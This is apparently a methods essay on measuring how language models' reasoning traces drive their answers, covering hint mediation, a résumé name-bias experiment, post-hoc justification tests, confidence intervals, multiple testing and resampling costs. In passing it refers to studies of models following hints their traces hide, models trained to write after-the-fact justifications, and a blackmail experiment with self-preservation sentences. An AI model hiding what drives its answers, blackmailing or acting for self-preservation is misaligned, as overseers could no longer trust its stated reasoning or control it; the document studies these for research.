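*Mediation analysis* splits the effect of a change into a part that passes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the reasoning as the intermediate step between question and answer. Zaman and Srivastava apply the same idea to traces that don't mention a hint:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint in prompt, trace written without it) − P(hinted answer | no hint, trace written without it)

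indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, trace written with it) − P(hinted answer | no hint, trace written without it)

In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without a hint and 60% with one, a total effect of 40 points. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the traces written without it gives 25%, so the direct effect is 5 points. Removing the hint but keeping the traces written with it gives 50%, so the indirect effect is 30 points. The remaining 5 points appear only when the hint and the traces written with it occur together.

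On every dataset, a significant part of the professor hint's effect on the three small models came through traces that didn't mention the professor. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which state the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black-square hints. In the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, part of the professor hint's effect came through traces that didn't mention the professor on one of two datasets. The metadata hint's indirect effect on this model was negative, meaning the traces lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

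An indirect effect shows that the text of the trace influences the answer, but that influence may come from a sentence that states the answer. A complete trace often ends with something like "so it must be B", and copying that sentence into a new prompt carries the answer over too. Macar and colleagues transplanted the trace in growing portions, which shows whether the bias is present before the model states an answer.

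### The résumé experiment

Macar and colleagues also studied a decision with no correct answer. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They changed only the name on each résumé, using four names stereotypically associated with a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man. They used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied. The average interview rate was 46.3%.

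They collected 500 base traces for each résumé and name, then drew just *one* rollout from each sentence. One rollout says almost nothing about an individual sentence, but similar sentences occur in many traces. The researchers replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters by similarity, and averaged over each cluster:

effect of a cluster = average over its sentences of [P(yes | trace up to and including the sentence) − P(yes | trace up to just before the sentence)]

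The cluster of sentences that most increased the interview rate included "But the question is whether he should be interviewed", which raised the rate by 7.5 points on one résumé. Macar and colleagues suggest that this sentence reminds the model that it is not making a final hiring decision. On another résumé, "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the rate by 5.9 points, perhaps because being bilingual has little to do with the job.

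Each effect is measured relative to what the model would otherwise have written at that point, so it doesn't always match the apparent meaning of the sentence. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the interview rate by 2.7 points on one résumé, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points on four others. By the time the model writes the second sentence, it may already have discussed the candidate's seniority, and "maybe" may be milder than the likely alternatives. Effects this small could also be noise, since the standard error for a cluster of 2,000 sentences could be as high as 1.6 points.

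### Sentences that predict a choice without causing it

The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" shows why the researchers needed rollouts. Of the traces that contain it, 99% end in "no", so it would rank near the top of any list of sentences ordered by their correlation with the final choice. But it has very little effect on that choice, because the model writes it only after the earlier text has made "no" almost certain. If 98.8% of rollouts started just before the sentence end in "no", and 99% of those started just after it do, the sentence has changed the rate by 0.2 points.

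Few researchers would mistake this sentence for a reason. A remark that the candidate is overqualified sounds like a reason, but it would have just as little effect if the model had nearly decided to reject him before writing it.

### How the names affected the reasoning

The researchers compared the names of Black women with those of White men because earlier work had found the largest difference in interview rates between these two groups. They measured how much more often each cluster's sentences appeared under one name than the other, and this difference had a correlation of 0.25 (p = 0.004) with the cluster's effect on the decision. Sentences that encourage an interview tended to be relatively more common for the Black female candidate, which matches the direction of the bias in earlier studies.

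This supports the idea that a name has its effect by changing which ordinary-looking sentences the model writes. But the correlation is only 0.25, so the clusters' effects account for only about 6% of the variation in the frequency differences.

The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in interview rates the sentences could explain. For each résumé, they fit a regression that predicted the decision in every base trace from the name and whether each kind of sentence appeared. If the gap between two names were 8 points, for example, and fell to 2 points once the regression included the sentences, the sentences would account for 75% of the gap. In the actual data, this *mediated* share averaged 77.5% over the eight résumés and was significant for five of them.

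The study describes 32 clusters per résumé, but the regression used 16, and the p-value for the correlation also fits 16 better. The 77.5% is also uncertain because, with 500 traces per name, the standard error of the gap is about 3 points, and a percentage of such a small gap can vary widely. The average also includes the three résumés without a significant result.

### The assumption behind the 77.5%

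Treating the mediated share as causal requires assuming that nothing else influences both the sentences and the decision. The experimenters controlled the name, so no outside factor can explain its association with the sentences or the decision. But they did not control which sentences the model wrote, so an outside factor could still explain the association between the sentences and the decision.

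In an invented example, the model leans towards an interview after its opening lines in 60% of traces for one name and 40% for another. In those traces, it always writes "His skills are relevant" and answers yes 90% of the time. In the rest, it never writes the sentence and answers yes 10% of the time. The interview rates are therefore 58% for the first name and 42% for the second. The name makes no difference among traces with the sentence or among traces without it. The regression would therefore attribute the whole 16-point gap to the sentence, even if banning the sentence would change nothing.

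Sentences that announce the decision create the same problem. If "Therefore, the answer is no" were one of the variables, it would account for almost the entire gap. The researchers' list of influential clusters includes one represented by "So maybe yes", so the actual regressions may contain some variables like this. The researchers note that the mediation analysis doesn't use the rollouts, and they use the analysis only to estimate how much of the gap the sentences can explain.

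The rollouts come closer to a causal estimate because they compare what happens before and after each sentence in the same trace. A researcher could multiply each cluster's rollout effect by the difference in how often the cluster appears under the two names, then add up the products. Sentences that only announce a decision would contribute almost nothing. The total would still be approximate, because a sentence can affect the choice by making later sentences more likely, and the sum would count part of that effect twice.

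The transplant experiment needs a weaker assumption because the researchers decide which text appears under the new prompt. It shows that the opening of a trace as a whole carries the bias, but it does not show which argument in the opening is responsible.

### Biased reasoning or justification after the fact

When a model follows a hint that its trace does not mention, the hint may have biased reasoning that still determined the answer, as Macar and colleagues argue. Alternatively, the model may have adopted the hinted answer first and then written an argument for it. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit this second explanation, because the hint does encourage arguments for the hinted answer.

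They prefer the first reading because the bias builds up gradually and because, in earlier work, more than 80% of hints failed to change the answer. Neither reason is conclusive. A model that had chosen B at the start could also argue for B one step at a time, and a model without the hint would become more likely to answer B as it read more of the argument. A model could also ignore most hints and still write justifications for the ones it adopts.

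Evidence from model activations is also ambiguous so far. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tries to predict a model's final answer from its activations before it starts reasoning. In the one reasoning model tested, the predictions were somewhat accurate, but altering the activations rarely changed the answer. The early signal could reflect a settled decision or only an initial preference that later reasoning can overturn.

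The rollouts without the hint can't distinguish between the two interpretations, but adding a second set with the hint still in the prompt could. In the invented figures below, the hinted answer appears in 20% of rollouts without the hint and 40% of rollouts with it, and the chosen trace ends in the hinted answer.

| Share of rollouts with the hinted answer | Start | After 3 sentences | Halfway | End |
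|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint removed, either reading | 20% | 25% | 60% | 99% |
| Hint kept, biased reasoning | 40% | 45% | 75% | 99% |
| Hint kept, justification after the fact | 40% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

With the hint kept, the curve starts at 40% under both readings, because 60% of runs from the same prompt reach another answer. The model therefore can't have settled on the hinted answer before it wrote anything. If it chooses early in the text and then justifies that choice, the curve should jump to nearly 100% while the argument is still weak, whereas it should rise as the argument develops if the reasoning determines the answer.

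A second test would keep the hint and have the model continue from the opening of a trace that leads towards another answer. The opening should come from the model's own runs with the hint, so that the model doesn't ignore it as foreign text. If the model often returns to the hinted answer without finding a fault in the opening, the hint is probably influencing the answer in a way the written argument doesn't show. If the model follows the opening to the other answer, the written argument affects what it decides.

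Researchers can check both tests on a model that is known to justify answers after the fact. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how to train one, using prompts that reveal the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning to support it. When the prompt contains the answer, the model's curve should be high from the start. If the curve rises gradually, the test can't distinguish the two readings.

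## How many traces support a conclusion

The curves in those tests, like all path shares and choice rates, are estimates from a limited number of traces. Their precision depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. In the Kimi study, the share of CDT answers to the survey question rose by 13.5 percentage points after training, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, but this result covers only one wording of one question.

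The 130 benchmark questions are the sample for the claim that training moved Kimi's views on decision theory in general. A net 22 answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, a shift of 17 percentage points, give or take 7. A claim about what this kind of training does to models would need several training runs, because all the traces from one trained model count as a single run.

### One prompt

When the prompt and settings stay fixed and every trace comes from a fresh conversation, the traces are independent draws from one distribution. The number that follow a path or end in a choice then has a binomial distribution. If a share p of N traces has some feature, then:

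standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N)

The 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share, p. Intervals built this way contain the true share in about 95% of samples. For a share of 50% in 100 traces, the margin is about ±10 points, and halving it takes 400 traces. These intervals account only for sampling error, so mislabeled traces can still put the true share outside them.

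The formula works badly for small counts. If 3 of 100 traces follow a path, it gives an interval from −0.3% to 6.3%, although a share can't be negative. The *Wilson interval*, which recalculates the standard error for each possible true share, runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. The free Python library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) calculates both.

Only the traces that follow a path can be used to estimate how often that path leads to a given choice. Under wording A of the twin prisoner's dilemma, 54 of the 60 dominance traces and 4 of the 40 symmetry traces ended in defection. The Wilson intervals are 80% to 95% and 4% to 23%, so the two rates clearly differ. But if only 5% of traces followed a path, a sample of 100 would include just five of them. Even if all five ended in defection, the exact interval would run from 48% to 100%. Collecting 100 traces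 on that path would require about 2,000 traces in total.

A comparison of two wordings contains sampling error from both. With 100 traces each and rates near 50%, the margin on the difference is ±14 points. To plan a study, a researcher can calculate how many traces per wording give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level:

N = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / d²

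Detecting the 24-point fall in defection from wording A to wording B takes about 64 traces per wording. Detecting a 10-point difference near 50% takes about 390 per wording, and a 5-point difference takes almost 1,600.

An interval computed from several pooled prompt variants measures uncertainty about the average over those variants, not about the result on a new one. In one version of the game, Gemma 4 chose Top 50% of the time only because it took the first-listed action every time. The 50% has almost no sampling error as an average over the 12 variants, but it would be badly wrong as a forecast for a thirteenth.

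### A class of questions

Most interesting claims concern a kind of decision, such as whether a model cooperates with copies of itself. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a larger, unseen population of questions. Error in the average then comes from both the choice of questions and the variation in the model's answers to each question. Sampling more traces per question reduces only the error from varying answers.

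The *design effect* measures how much information is lost by asking the same questions repeatedly:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of traces per question, and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. ρ is 0 if every question has the same choice rate, and 1 if the model always gives the same answer to a given question but different answers to different questions. Dividing the total number of traces by the design effect gives the number of independent answers, each to a new question, that would be equally informative.

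Suppose a researcher collects 100 traces on each of 20 questions, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the 2,000 traces carry as much information as about 65 independent answers. If the overall choice rate is 50%, the margin of error is ±12 points, whereas the binomial formula with N = 2,000 would give ±2. A ρ of 0.3 is not extreme. At an overall rate of 50%, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 27 points in choice rates across questions.

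| Questions | Traces per question | Total traces | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 30.7 | 65 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 300.7 | 67 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 6.7 | 299 |

With ρ at 0.3, no number of traces can make 20 questions worth more than 20 / 0.3, or about 67, independent answers. Miller works through a similar case where the rates for individual questions are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average by a third, asking four times reduces it by half, and no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two thirds.

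Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise. In his example of a true-or-false test, the model's rates at temperature 1 are again spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 0, rates above 50% become 100% and rates below 50% become 0%. Repeated answers to a question then agree, but the variance between questions triples, and sampling more traces can't reduce it.

Treating the questions as a random draw is an approximation, because researchers usually write them or pick them from an existing collection. The interval therefore applies, at best, to other questions that the same people might have written or picked.

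### Clustered standard errors

A researcher doesn't need to know ρ to calculate a suitable margin. The *clustered standard error* uses the data directly. Each trace has a deviation, which is its outcome (1 or 0) minus the overall rate. The researcher adds up the deviations within each question and squares each total:

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared question totals) / total number of traces

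If answers to the same question tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up before the sum is squared and the standard error grows, whereas unrelated deviations mostly cancel. When every question has the same number of traces, the method gives nearly the same result as treating each question's choice rate as one observation.

The correction can be large. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests with related questions. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, where many questions share a passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each question into several languages, and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. In the example with 20 questions and 100 traces each, the clustered standard error would be about 5.5 times the ordinary one.

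The right cluster is the largest unit whose members share something that could affect the result. Several variants of one question belong in the same cluster, as do four versions of a résumé that differ only in the name. In a resampling study, the base trace is often the right cluster. Macar and colleagues drew 100 rollouts at every sentence, but an average over all of one model's planning sentences still comes from only 20 base traces.

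Estimates for neighbouring sentences can share data. In the design that Bogdan and colleagues describe, the rollouts that keep sentence 12 also serve as the rollouts that lack sentence 13. If cooperation is overrepresented in those rollouts by chance, sentence 12 will seem to increase cooperation and sentence 13 will seem to reduce it.

Clustered standard errors are often too small when there are few clusters. Foster had only 12 variants when he tested how the models responded to Row's prize, so he added a *wild cluster bootstrap*. This method creates many artificial datasets in which the prize has no effect. In each one, it multiplies all of a variant's deviations by the same random number, which keeps related replies together. The p-value is the proportion of artificial datasets with a result at least as strong as the real one. As an alternative, evalci can resample whole clusters at random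 and recalculate the result each time.

### More questions or more traces

A researcher who compares two wordings should use the same questions for both and analyse the difference for each question. This removes the part of the variation that affects both wordings, such as a general tendency to cooperate when the stakes are low. If the choice rates under the two wordings are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance due to the choice of questions. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his formula gives one half.)

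The same formula can help researchers choose between sampling more questions and sampling more traces per question. Suppose the effect of a new wording varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and answers to each question vary as much as in the earlier example. With 50 questions and 100 traces per question and wording, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 6.4 points. With 200 questions and 5 traces per question and wording, it has the same chance of detecting an average effect of 6.0 points, using a fifth as many traces in total.

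Researchers can learn almost nothing about the mix of reasoning paths on any one question from five traces. They need many traces on the same prompt to study how a model reaches that decision, and many prompts to study how it decides in general. One way to do both is to ask a broad set of questions a few times each and sample a random handful of them many more times.

### Rare and unseen paths

If a path never appears in N traces, its true share may still be above zero. A path with share p is absent from all N traces with probability (1 − p)^N. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so 3/N is the approximate upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Claude Fable 5 named functional decision theory as its favourite in 100 of 100 answers, so other answers could still have a true share of up to about 3%.

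By the same calculation, it takes about 300 traces to have a 95% chance of seeing a path with a 1% share at least once, and about 3,000 for a path with a 0.1% share.

The limit of 3/N applies to a path that the researcher defined in advance. It doesn't apply to "everything that hasn't appeared yet", since a model could have hundreds of very rare paths that together make up a large share. The *Good–Turing estimate*, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, deals with this case:

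share of traces on unseen paths ≈ number of paths seen exactly once / N

Suppose 100 traces follow nine paths, with 45, 25, 12, 8, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 traces. Three paths appear only once, so about 3% of the model's traces probably follow paths that the sample has missed. If the researcher set aside each trace in turn and compared it with the other 99, exactly three traces would be on a new path, so the 101st trace should be on a new path about 3% of the time.

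With so few single traces, the estimate is rough, and a count of zero doesn't prove that the list of paths is complete. The estimate also depends on how finely the researcher divides the paths. If every differently worded argument counts as its own path, nearly every trace will have its own path, and the estimate will be close to 100%. A labelling error can also create a false single trace. HDBSCAN, by contrast, can't report a path with only one trace because it requires a minimum group size, so someone would have to read the unassigned traces and decide which share an argument.

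### Associations that appear by chance

With two paths and two choices, the gap between the choice rates describes how strongly path and choice are related. With more paths, researchers often use *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the path reduces uncertainty about the choice:

mutual information = sum over paths and choices of P(path, choice) × ln [P(path, choice) / (P(path) × P(choice))]

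Mutual information, measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm, is zero if path and choice are unrelated. For two equally common choices, its maximum is 0.69, which means the path determines the choice. Under wording A, it is 0.36, so knowing the path removes about half of the uncertainty about the choice.

When researchers calculate mutual information from counts, the result is too high on average. Suppose ten paths each have ten traces and every path leads to defection half the time. Some paths will show seven defections and others four, just by chance, and the formula treats these differences as real. With K paths, M choices and N traces, the average excess is approximately:

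(K − 1) × (M − 1) / (2N)

With ten paths, two choices and 100 traces, the estimated mutual information between path and choice is on average 0.045 nats too high, even if the two are unrelated. For unrelated paths and choices, the estimate would exceed 0.085 nats about one time in 20. Sorting the same traces into 30 clusters would raise the average excess to about 0.145 nats, so a finer clustering can appear to predict choices better when it doesn't.

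The upward bias of KL divergence has a similar formula. For two sets of n₁ and n₂ rollouts from identical distributions over K outcomes, the expected value is approximately:

(K − 1) / 2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 100 rollouts in each set, a sentence with no effect would score about 0.01 on average if there are two outcomes and about 0.05 if there are six. Both approximations assume that every outcome is common enough to appear several times in each set.

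These values aren't directly comparable with published scores. Macar and colleagues report scores of about 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation sentences, below the 0.01 expected by chance with two outcomes and 100 rollouts per set. Scores that low are possible if most rollouts have the same outcome, or if the researchers pooled rollouts from many sentences before calculating the divergence. Smoothing, which adds a small amount to every count, also lowers the scores. Some adjustment is often necessary because the formula gives infinity when an outcome occurs without the sentence but never with it. The paper's text doesn't describe a rule for pooling or smoothing, so anyone comparing the scores with chance should check the published code.

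Chance can also raise the importance scores of some categories more than others. The stricter importance score keeps only rollouts in which the removed idea never returns, and planning ideas return more often than statements about survival, so fewer rollouts remain for planning sentences. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, neither sentence affects them, and the comparison set has 100 rollouts. The expected score would be 0.011 for a survival sentence with 80 remaining rollouts and 0.055 for a planning sentence with 10, making the planning sentence appear five times as important. Whether this contributed to the published difference between the categories depends on how many rollouts remained and how the researchers combined them.

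A *permutation test* avoids these approximations. The researcher keeps the path labels fixed, randomly shuffles the choices among the traces, and recalculates the mutual information. Shuffling breaks any real link between path and choice, so a few thousand repetitions show which values occur by chance. The average of the shuffled values estimates the excess, and the proportion of them that equal or exceed the real value is the p-value. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001.

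For KL divergence, the researcher pools the rollouts with and without the sentence and randomly divides them into two sets of the original sizes. Any smoothing or filtering has to be the same in every shuffle. If the data come from several prompt variants, the researcher must shuffle within each variant. Otherwise, a variant that produces both more symmetry arguments and more cooperation would create an association that the test cannot distinguish from a real one.

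Reporting the chance value next to the measured one helps readers interpret both. Foster does this for the average distance between the models' choice shares and the equilibrium. When Claude Haiku had access to random numbers, its average error was 2.2 percentage points, but a perfect equilibrium player would have had an error of 1.9 points with the same number of replies. GPT-6 Luna's error was 4.8 points, well above the chance value. When a question has only two outcomes, the plain difference between two choice rates is a good alternative to the distance, because it can be positive or negative, so chance errors cancel out in an average.

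### Testing many paths

If a researcher tests whether each of 20 paths is linked to the choice, and none is, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will be significant at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. A single permutation test of the whole table avoids this problem, but it doesn't show which paths are linked to the choice.

*Holm's method* limits the chance of even one false finding. The researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping when a result exceeds 0.05. The more lenient *Benjamini–Hochberg method* limits the expected proportion of false findings among the significant results. Suppose five paths have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.6. Two of them are significant under Holm's method and four under the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Holm's method suits a claim about one particular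 path, while the Benjamini–Hochberg method can produce a list of paths to test again.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the final report. Chandrahas applied this rule to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. Nine models make 36 pairs, and after Holm's correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose p-value was about 0.03 before the correction. He had only the average scores, so he couldn't pair the models' answers question by question. A paired test might find more of the gaps significant.

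In the résumé experiment, the mediation result was significant at the 5% level for five of eight résumés, and Macar and colleagues mention no correction for multiple testing. If there were no mediation, five or more significant results in eight independent tests would be extremely unlikely, so multiple testing doesn't explain the overall result. But it is uncertain which of the five results would remain significant after correction.

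Lists of the largest effects need more caution. For each résumé, Macar and colleagues list the five sentences that most increased the interview rate and the five that most reduced it. If 32 clusters had no real effects and each estimate had a standard error of 1.6 points, the largest estimate would still average about 3.3 points. Real effects on such a list also tend to be overestimated, because an error that exaggerates an effect makes it more likely to be listed.

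An effect that repeats across résumés is better evidence than one that is merely large. A sentence saying that the question is whether to interview the candidate is among the top five for all eight résumés, with effects from 1.2 to 7.5 points. "Okay, let's see" is among the most negative sentences for two résumés and the most positive for another, as would be expected from noise.

### Codes written after reading the traces

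A researcher who reads the traces before choosing what to code can find patterns that exist only in that sample. Suppose a model defects in half of its traces, and 1,000 different words each appear in exactly six traces. By chance, about 31 of these words will appear only in traces with the same final choice. Someone who noticed one of these words could easily think of a reason for the pattern, turn the word into a code and find a perfect association.

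No standard correction fits this case, because nobody can count the patterns a reader would have noticed had they been present. In many studies, researchers still need to develop their codes from the traces, as Foster did, and as Macar and colleagues did by reading more than 100 of them. This does little harm when the codes only describe what the traces contain, but it matters more when the researcher then tests whether the codes predict the choice.

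As with clusters, the remedy is to test the finished codes on new traces. Social scientists who code interviews may have no second set of interviews, but a researcher studying a language model can usually run the same prompt another 500 times. The new sample should use the same model version and settings. The researcher can also publish the codes and the planned test before collecting the new traces.

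### Choosing which traces to quote

The larger the sample, the more extreme its most extreme trace will be. If a model writes something in 0.5% of its traces, there is only a 39% chance that it will appear in a sample of 100, but it is almost certain to appear in a sample of 1,000. A reader who sees only that passage can't tell how unusual it is. The insults in the Kimi study gave a misleading impression of what training had changed until the researchers counted similar passages in both versions of the model.

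Selecting examples by a rule fixed in advance prevents the researcher from choosing the most dramatic one. To illustrate one of their results, Bogdan and colleagues used the problem whose number came first alphabetically among the ten they analysed, and chose at random between its correct and incorrect traces. Foster used a random number generator with a fixed seed to select the 68 replies he read, so others can reproduce the selection.

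A striking trace can be worth quoting, especially if the claim is only that a model sometimes reasons in a certain way. The researcher should say how many traces they searched and how many contained something similar. They can also quote a typical trace for comparison, such as the one closest to the centre of its cluster.

### Studying only questions with split choices

Researchers look for questions on which a model's results vary between runs, because traces that all lead to the same choice can't explain a difference between choices. Bogdan and colleagues ran 1,000 mathematics problems ten times each and selected ten that the model solved in 25% to 75% of runs. Macar and colleagues ran each résumé prompt 100 times and kept eight whose answers varied.

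Studying only questions with mixed choices makes the experiments possible, but the results then apply only to borderline decisions. Suppose 50 of 500 questions have mixed choices, and on those 50 the choice rates differ by 40 points between two reasoning paths. If the model makes the same choice on both paths for the other 450, the average gap over the whole set is only 4 points. Reporting just the 40 points would greatly exaggerate how often the path makes a difference to the choice, even if the claim is only that the path predicts the choice.

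Selecting questions by a noisy result also lets some through by luck. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of producing three to seven correct answers in ten runs, so it might be mistaken for one with mixed results. The same could have happened with the 40 questions that Macar and colleagues selected for the effect of a hint. If the model's true chance of giving the hinted answer were 20% both with and without the hint, 100 runs of each would still show a rise of more than 10 percentage points about 4% of the time. How many of the 40 got in by luck depends on how many questions Macar and colleagues screened.

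To avoid this bias, the researcher should select questions using one set of runs and estimate all effects from new runs. The estimates for questions that were selected only by chance will then fall towards their true values. The researcher should also report the selection rule and the proportion of questions that met it. A small random sample of the rejected questions would help show whether the model reasons differently when its choice is nearly certain.

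### Reporting checklist

A report on a study of this kind should give:

- the population behind each claim (one prompt, a set of variants or a class of questions), with the number of questions, variants and traces, including unusable ones
- the count and a 95% confidence interval for each path share and choice rate
- standard errors clustered by question, scenario or base trace where several traces share one, and the number of clusters
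- the upper limit for any path described as absent, and the number of paths seen only once
- the value expected by chance next to each mutual information score, KL divergence or average absolute error, with any smoothing or pooling rule
- the number of paths, wordings and judge prompts compared, including unreported ones, and the correction for multiple testing
- which codes the researchers wrote after reading traces, and whether they tested them on new ones
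- the rule for choosing quoted traces, and how common similar traces are
- the rule for choosing questions and base traces, and how many candidates it excluded

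## What the designs cost and what access they need

Larger samples give more precise results, but they require the model to write more text. Commercial providers charge by the token, and they charge three to five times as much for text a model writes (output), including reasoning traces, as for text it reads (input).

### Token formulas

Let L be the average length of a trace in tokens, including the final choice. For whole-trace sampling:

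output tokens = number of traces × L

In resampling, a rollout from the start of a base trace writes about L tokens and a rollout from near the end writes very few. The average rollout is therefore about half a trace:

output tokens = base traces × sentences per trace × rollouts per sentence × L/2

If a trace has 5,000 tokens and 100 sentences, 1,000 whole traces take 5 million tokens, while 100 rollouts from every sentence of one base trace take about 25 million. Macar and colleagues used 20 base traces per model in the blackmail experiment. At these lengths, that would take about 500 million tokens per model.

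The second formula also covers transplants. Forty transplanted traces with 100 rollouts per sentence would take a billion tokens. Finding suitable questions takes another million tokens for each question tried, including the rejected ones, because each needs 100 runs with a hint and 100 without. In the sparse design of the résumé experiment, each trace takes 5,000 tokens and its rollouts take 250,000, so 500 traces take 127.5 million.

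These figures can be too low because some edits make a model write much more, and the resilience measure needs another rollout each time the removed idea returns.

### Prices

In September 2026, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed output from DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.98 per million tokens, or $3.96 during peak hours. At those prices, the output alone would cost:

| Design | Output tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
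|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 whole traces | 5 million | $10 | $20 |
| 1 base trace, 100 rollouts per sentence | 25 million | $50 | $99 |
| 40 transplanted traces, 30 rollouts at every fourth sentence | 75 million | $149 | $297 |
| 500 traces, 1 rollout per sentence | 127.5 million | $252 | $505 |
| 20 base traces, 100 rollouts per sentence | 500 million | $990 | $1,980 |
| 40 transplanted traces, 100 rollouts per sentence | 1 billion | $1,980 | $3,960 |

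At the prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* as of December 2026, the same 1,000 whole traces would cost $2.50 with Claude Haiku 5.5, $50 with Sonnet 5.5, $100 with Opus 5.5 and $200 with Fable 5.2.

Prices also change quickly. In May 2026, DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, so the design with 20 base traces would have cost $435 instead of $990. If a study reports its token counts, readers can work out the cost at current prices.

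Cost already limits what researchers learn about commercial models. Foster took smaller samples from these models, which raised the margin of error for a single game and role from about 4.5 to 9 percentage points.

### Judge models and human readers

Labeling 1,000 traces with a judge model might take 6 million input tokens, including the code definitions repeated for each trace, and 200,000 output tokens. With Sonnet 5.5, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that costs $14. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each set of labels, the cost rises to $24. Each additional judge prompt adds about the same amount.

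Resampling 20 base traces produces 200,000 final choices. A program can read them for free if each ends in a fixed sentence, but judging whether an email amounts to blackmail requires a model. At 1,000 input tokens per judgement, this would cost about $20 with Haiku 5.5 and $400 with Sonnet 5.5, plus a little for generating the labels.

Human labels cost far more than generating traces. A trace of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, or 15 minutes of reading. The earlier example of correcting a judge's errors used 400 human-labelled traces, which would take one reader 100 hours. At $25 an hour, that is $2,500, about 250 times the off-peak cost of generating 1,000 traces with V4 Pro. A second reader would double the labelling cost. Generating fewer traces therefore saves little in whole-trace sampling, and the savings below matter mainly for resampling.

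### Ways to spend less on resampling

Five hundred base traces with one rollout per sentence use about as many tokens as five with 100 rollouts per sentence, so the sparse design doesn't save tokens in itself. It lets the researcher cover more traces but gives no usable estimate for any individual sentence.

Many traces settle on an answer well before they end, so the researcher could skip rollouts from the sentences after that point. Skipping the second half of each trace removes half of the rollouts but only a quarter of the tokens, because rollouts from late sentences are short. The researcher would also miss any late change in the answer.

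The researcher can also sample more where the choice is uncertain. Estimating a choice rate of 98% takes about a thirteenth as many rollouts as estimating a rate of 50% with the same standard error. The researcher doesn't know the rates in advance, but a first pass can estimate them. For example, 30 rollouts from every tenth sentence take about 0.75 million tokens. If the choice rate changes in two of the ten stretches between those sentences, 100 rollouts from each of the 20 sentences in them take about 5 million more. The total is less than a quarter of the 25 million for the full design.

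The first pass can miss even large changes. With 30 rollouts at each point, the margin of error on a difference between two points is about ±25 percentage points near a rate of 50%. The first pass would also miss two opposite changes within the same stretch. As with selecting questions, the final estimates should come only from the second set of runs.

*Prompt caching* reduces the cost of input. Every rollout resends the question and the first part of the base trace, and the provider can store the computation for this prefix and reuse it. With 20 base traces, the repeated prefixes add up to about 500 million input tokens, which cost $330 at DeepSeek's off-peak price. If they all qualify for its cached price, they cost $11, which lowers the total bill by about a quarter. The discount depends on the provider. DeepSeek charges a thirtieth of its normal input price for cached text, and Doubleword,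 a company that hosts V4 Pro, charges a tenth. Caching doesn't affect the results, but the requests have to arrive while the prefix is still stored. It saves almost nothing in whole-trace sampling with a short question.

Batch processing is cheaper but slower. Anthropic takes 50% off both input and output. Doubleword halves its real-time price for V4 Pro if the customer can wait up to 24 hours. Batches suit designs fixed in advance, because a researcher who needs each round of results to choose the next could wait a day per round. DeepSeek also offers 50% off for off-peak use, which only requires avoiding seven hours each weekday.

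### Forking Fast

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) developed a way to estimate, from fewer rollouts, how the distribution of final answers changes along a trace. With hundreds of rollouts at each position, they found that the distribution stays level or drifts slowly for long stretches and changes sharply at a few *forking points*. Most of the smaller jumps in a study with few rollouts per position are sampling noise. Within a level stretch, neighbouring positions have nearly the same distribution, so their rollouts can be combined.

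The method first uses a change-point algorithm to divide the trace wherever the answer counts shift. A penalty for each division keeps it from treating every fluctuation as a fork. It then averages the counts from nearby positions within each stretch, giving the closest ones the most weight. It chooses the penalty and the averaging width by fitting to four fifths of the rollouts and checking how well the fit predicts the rest.

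One study tested its method on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, resampling Llama 3 at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence. For reference, it also drew 200 continuations from each likely next token at every position. The whole dataset took 1.77 billion tokens.

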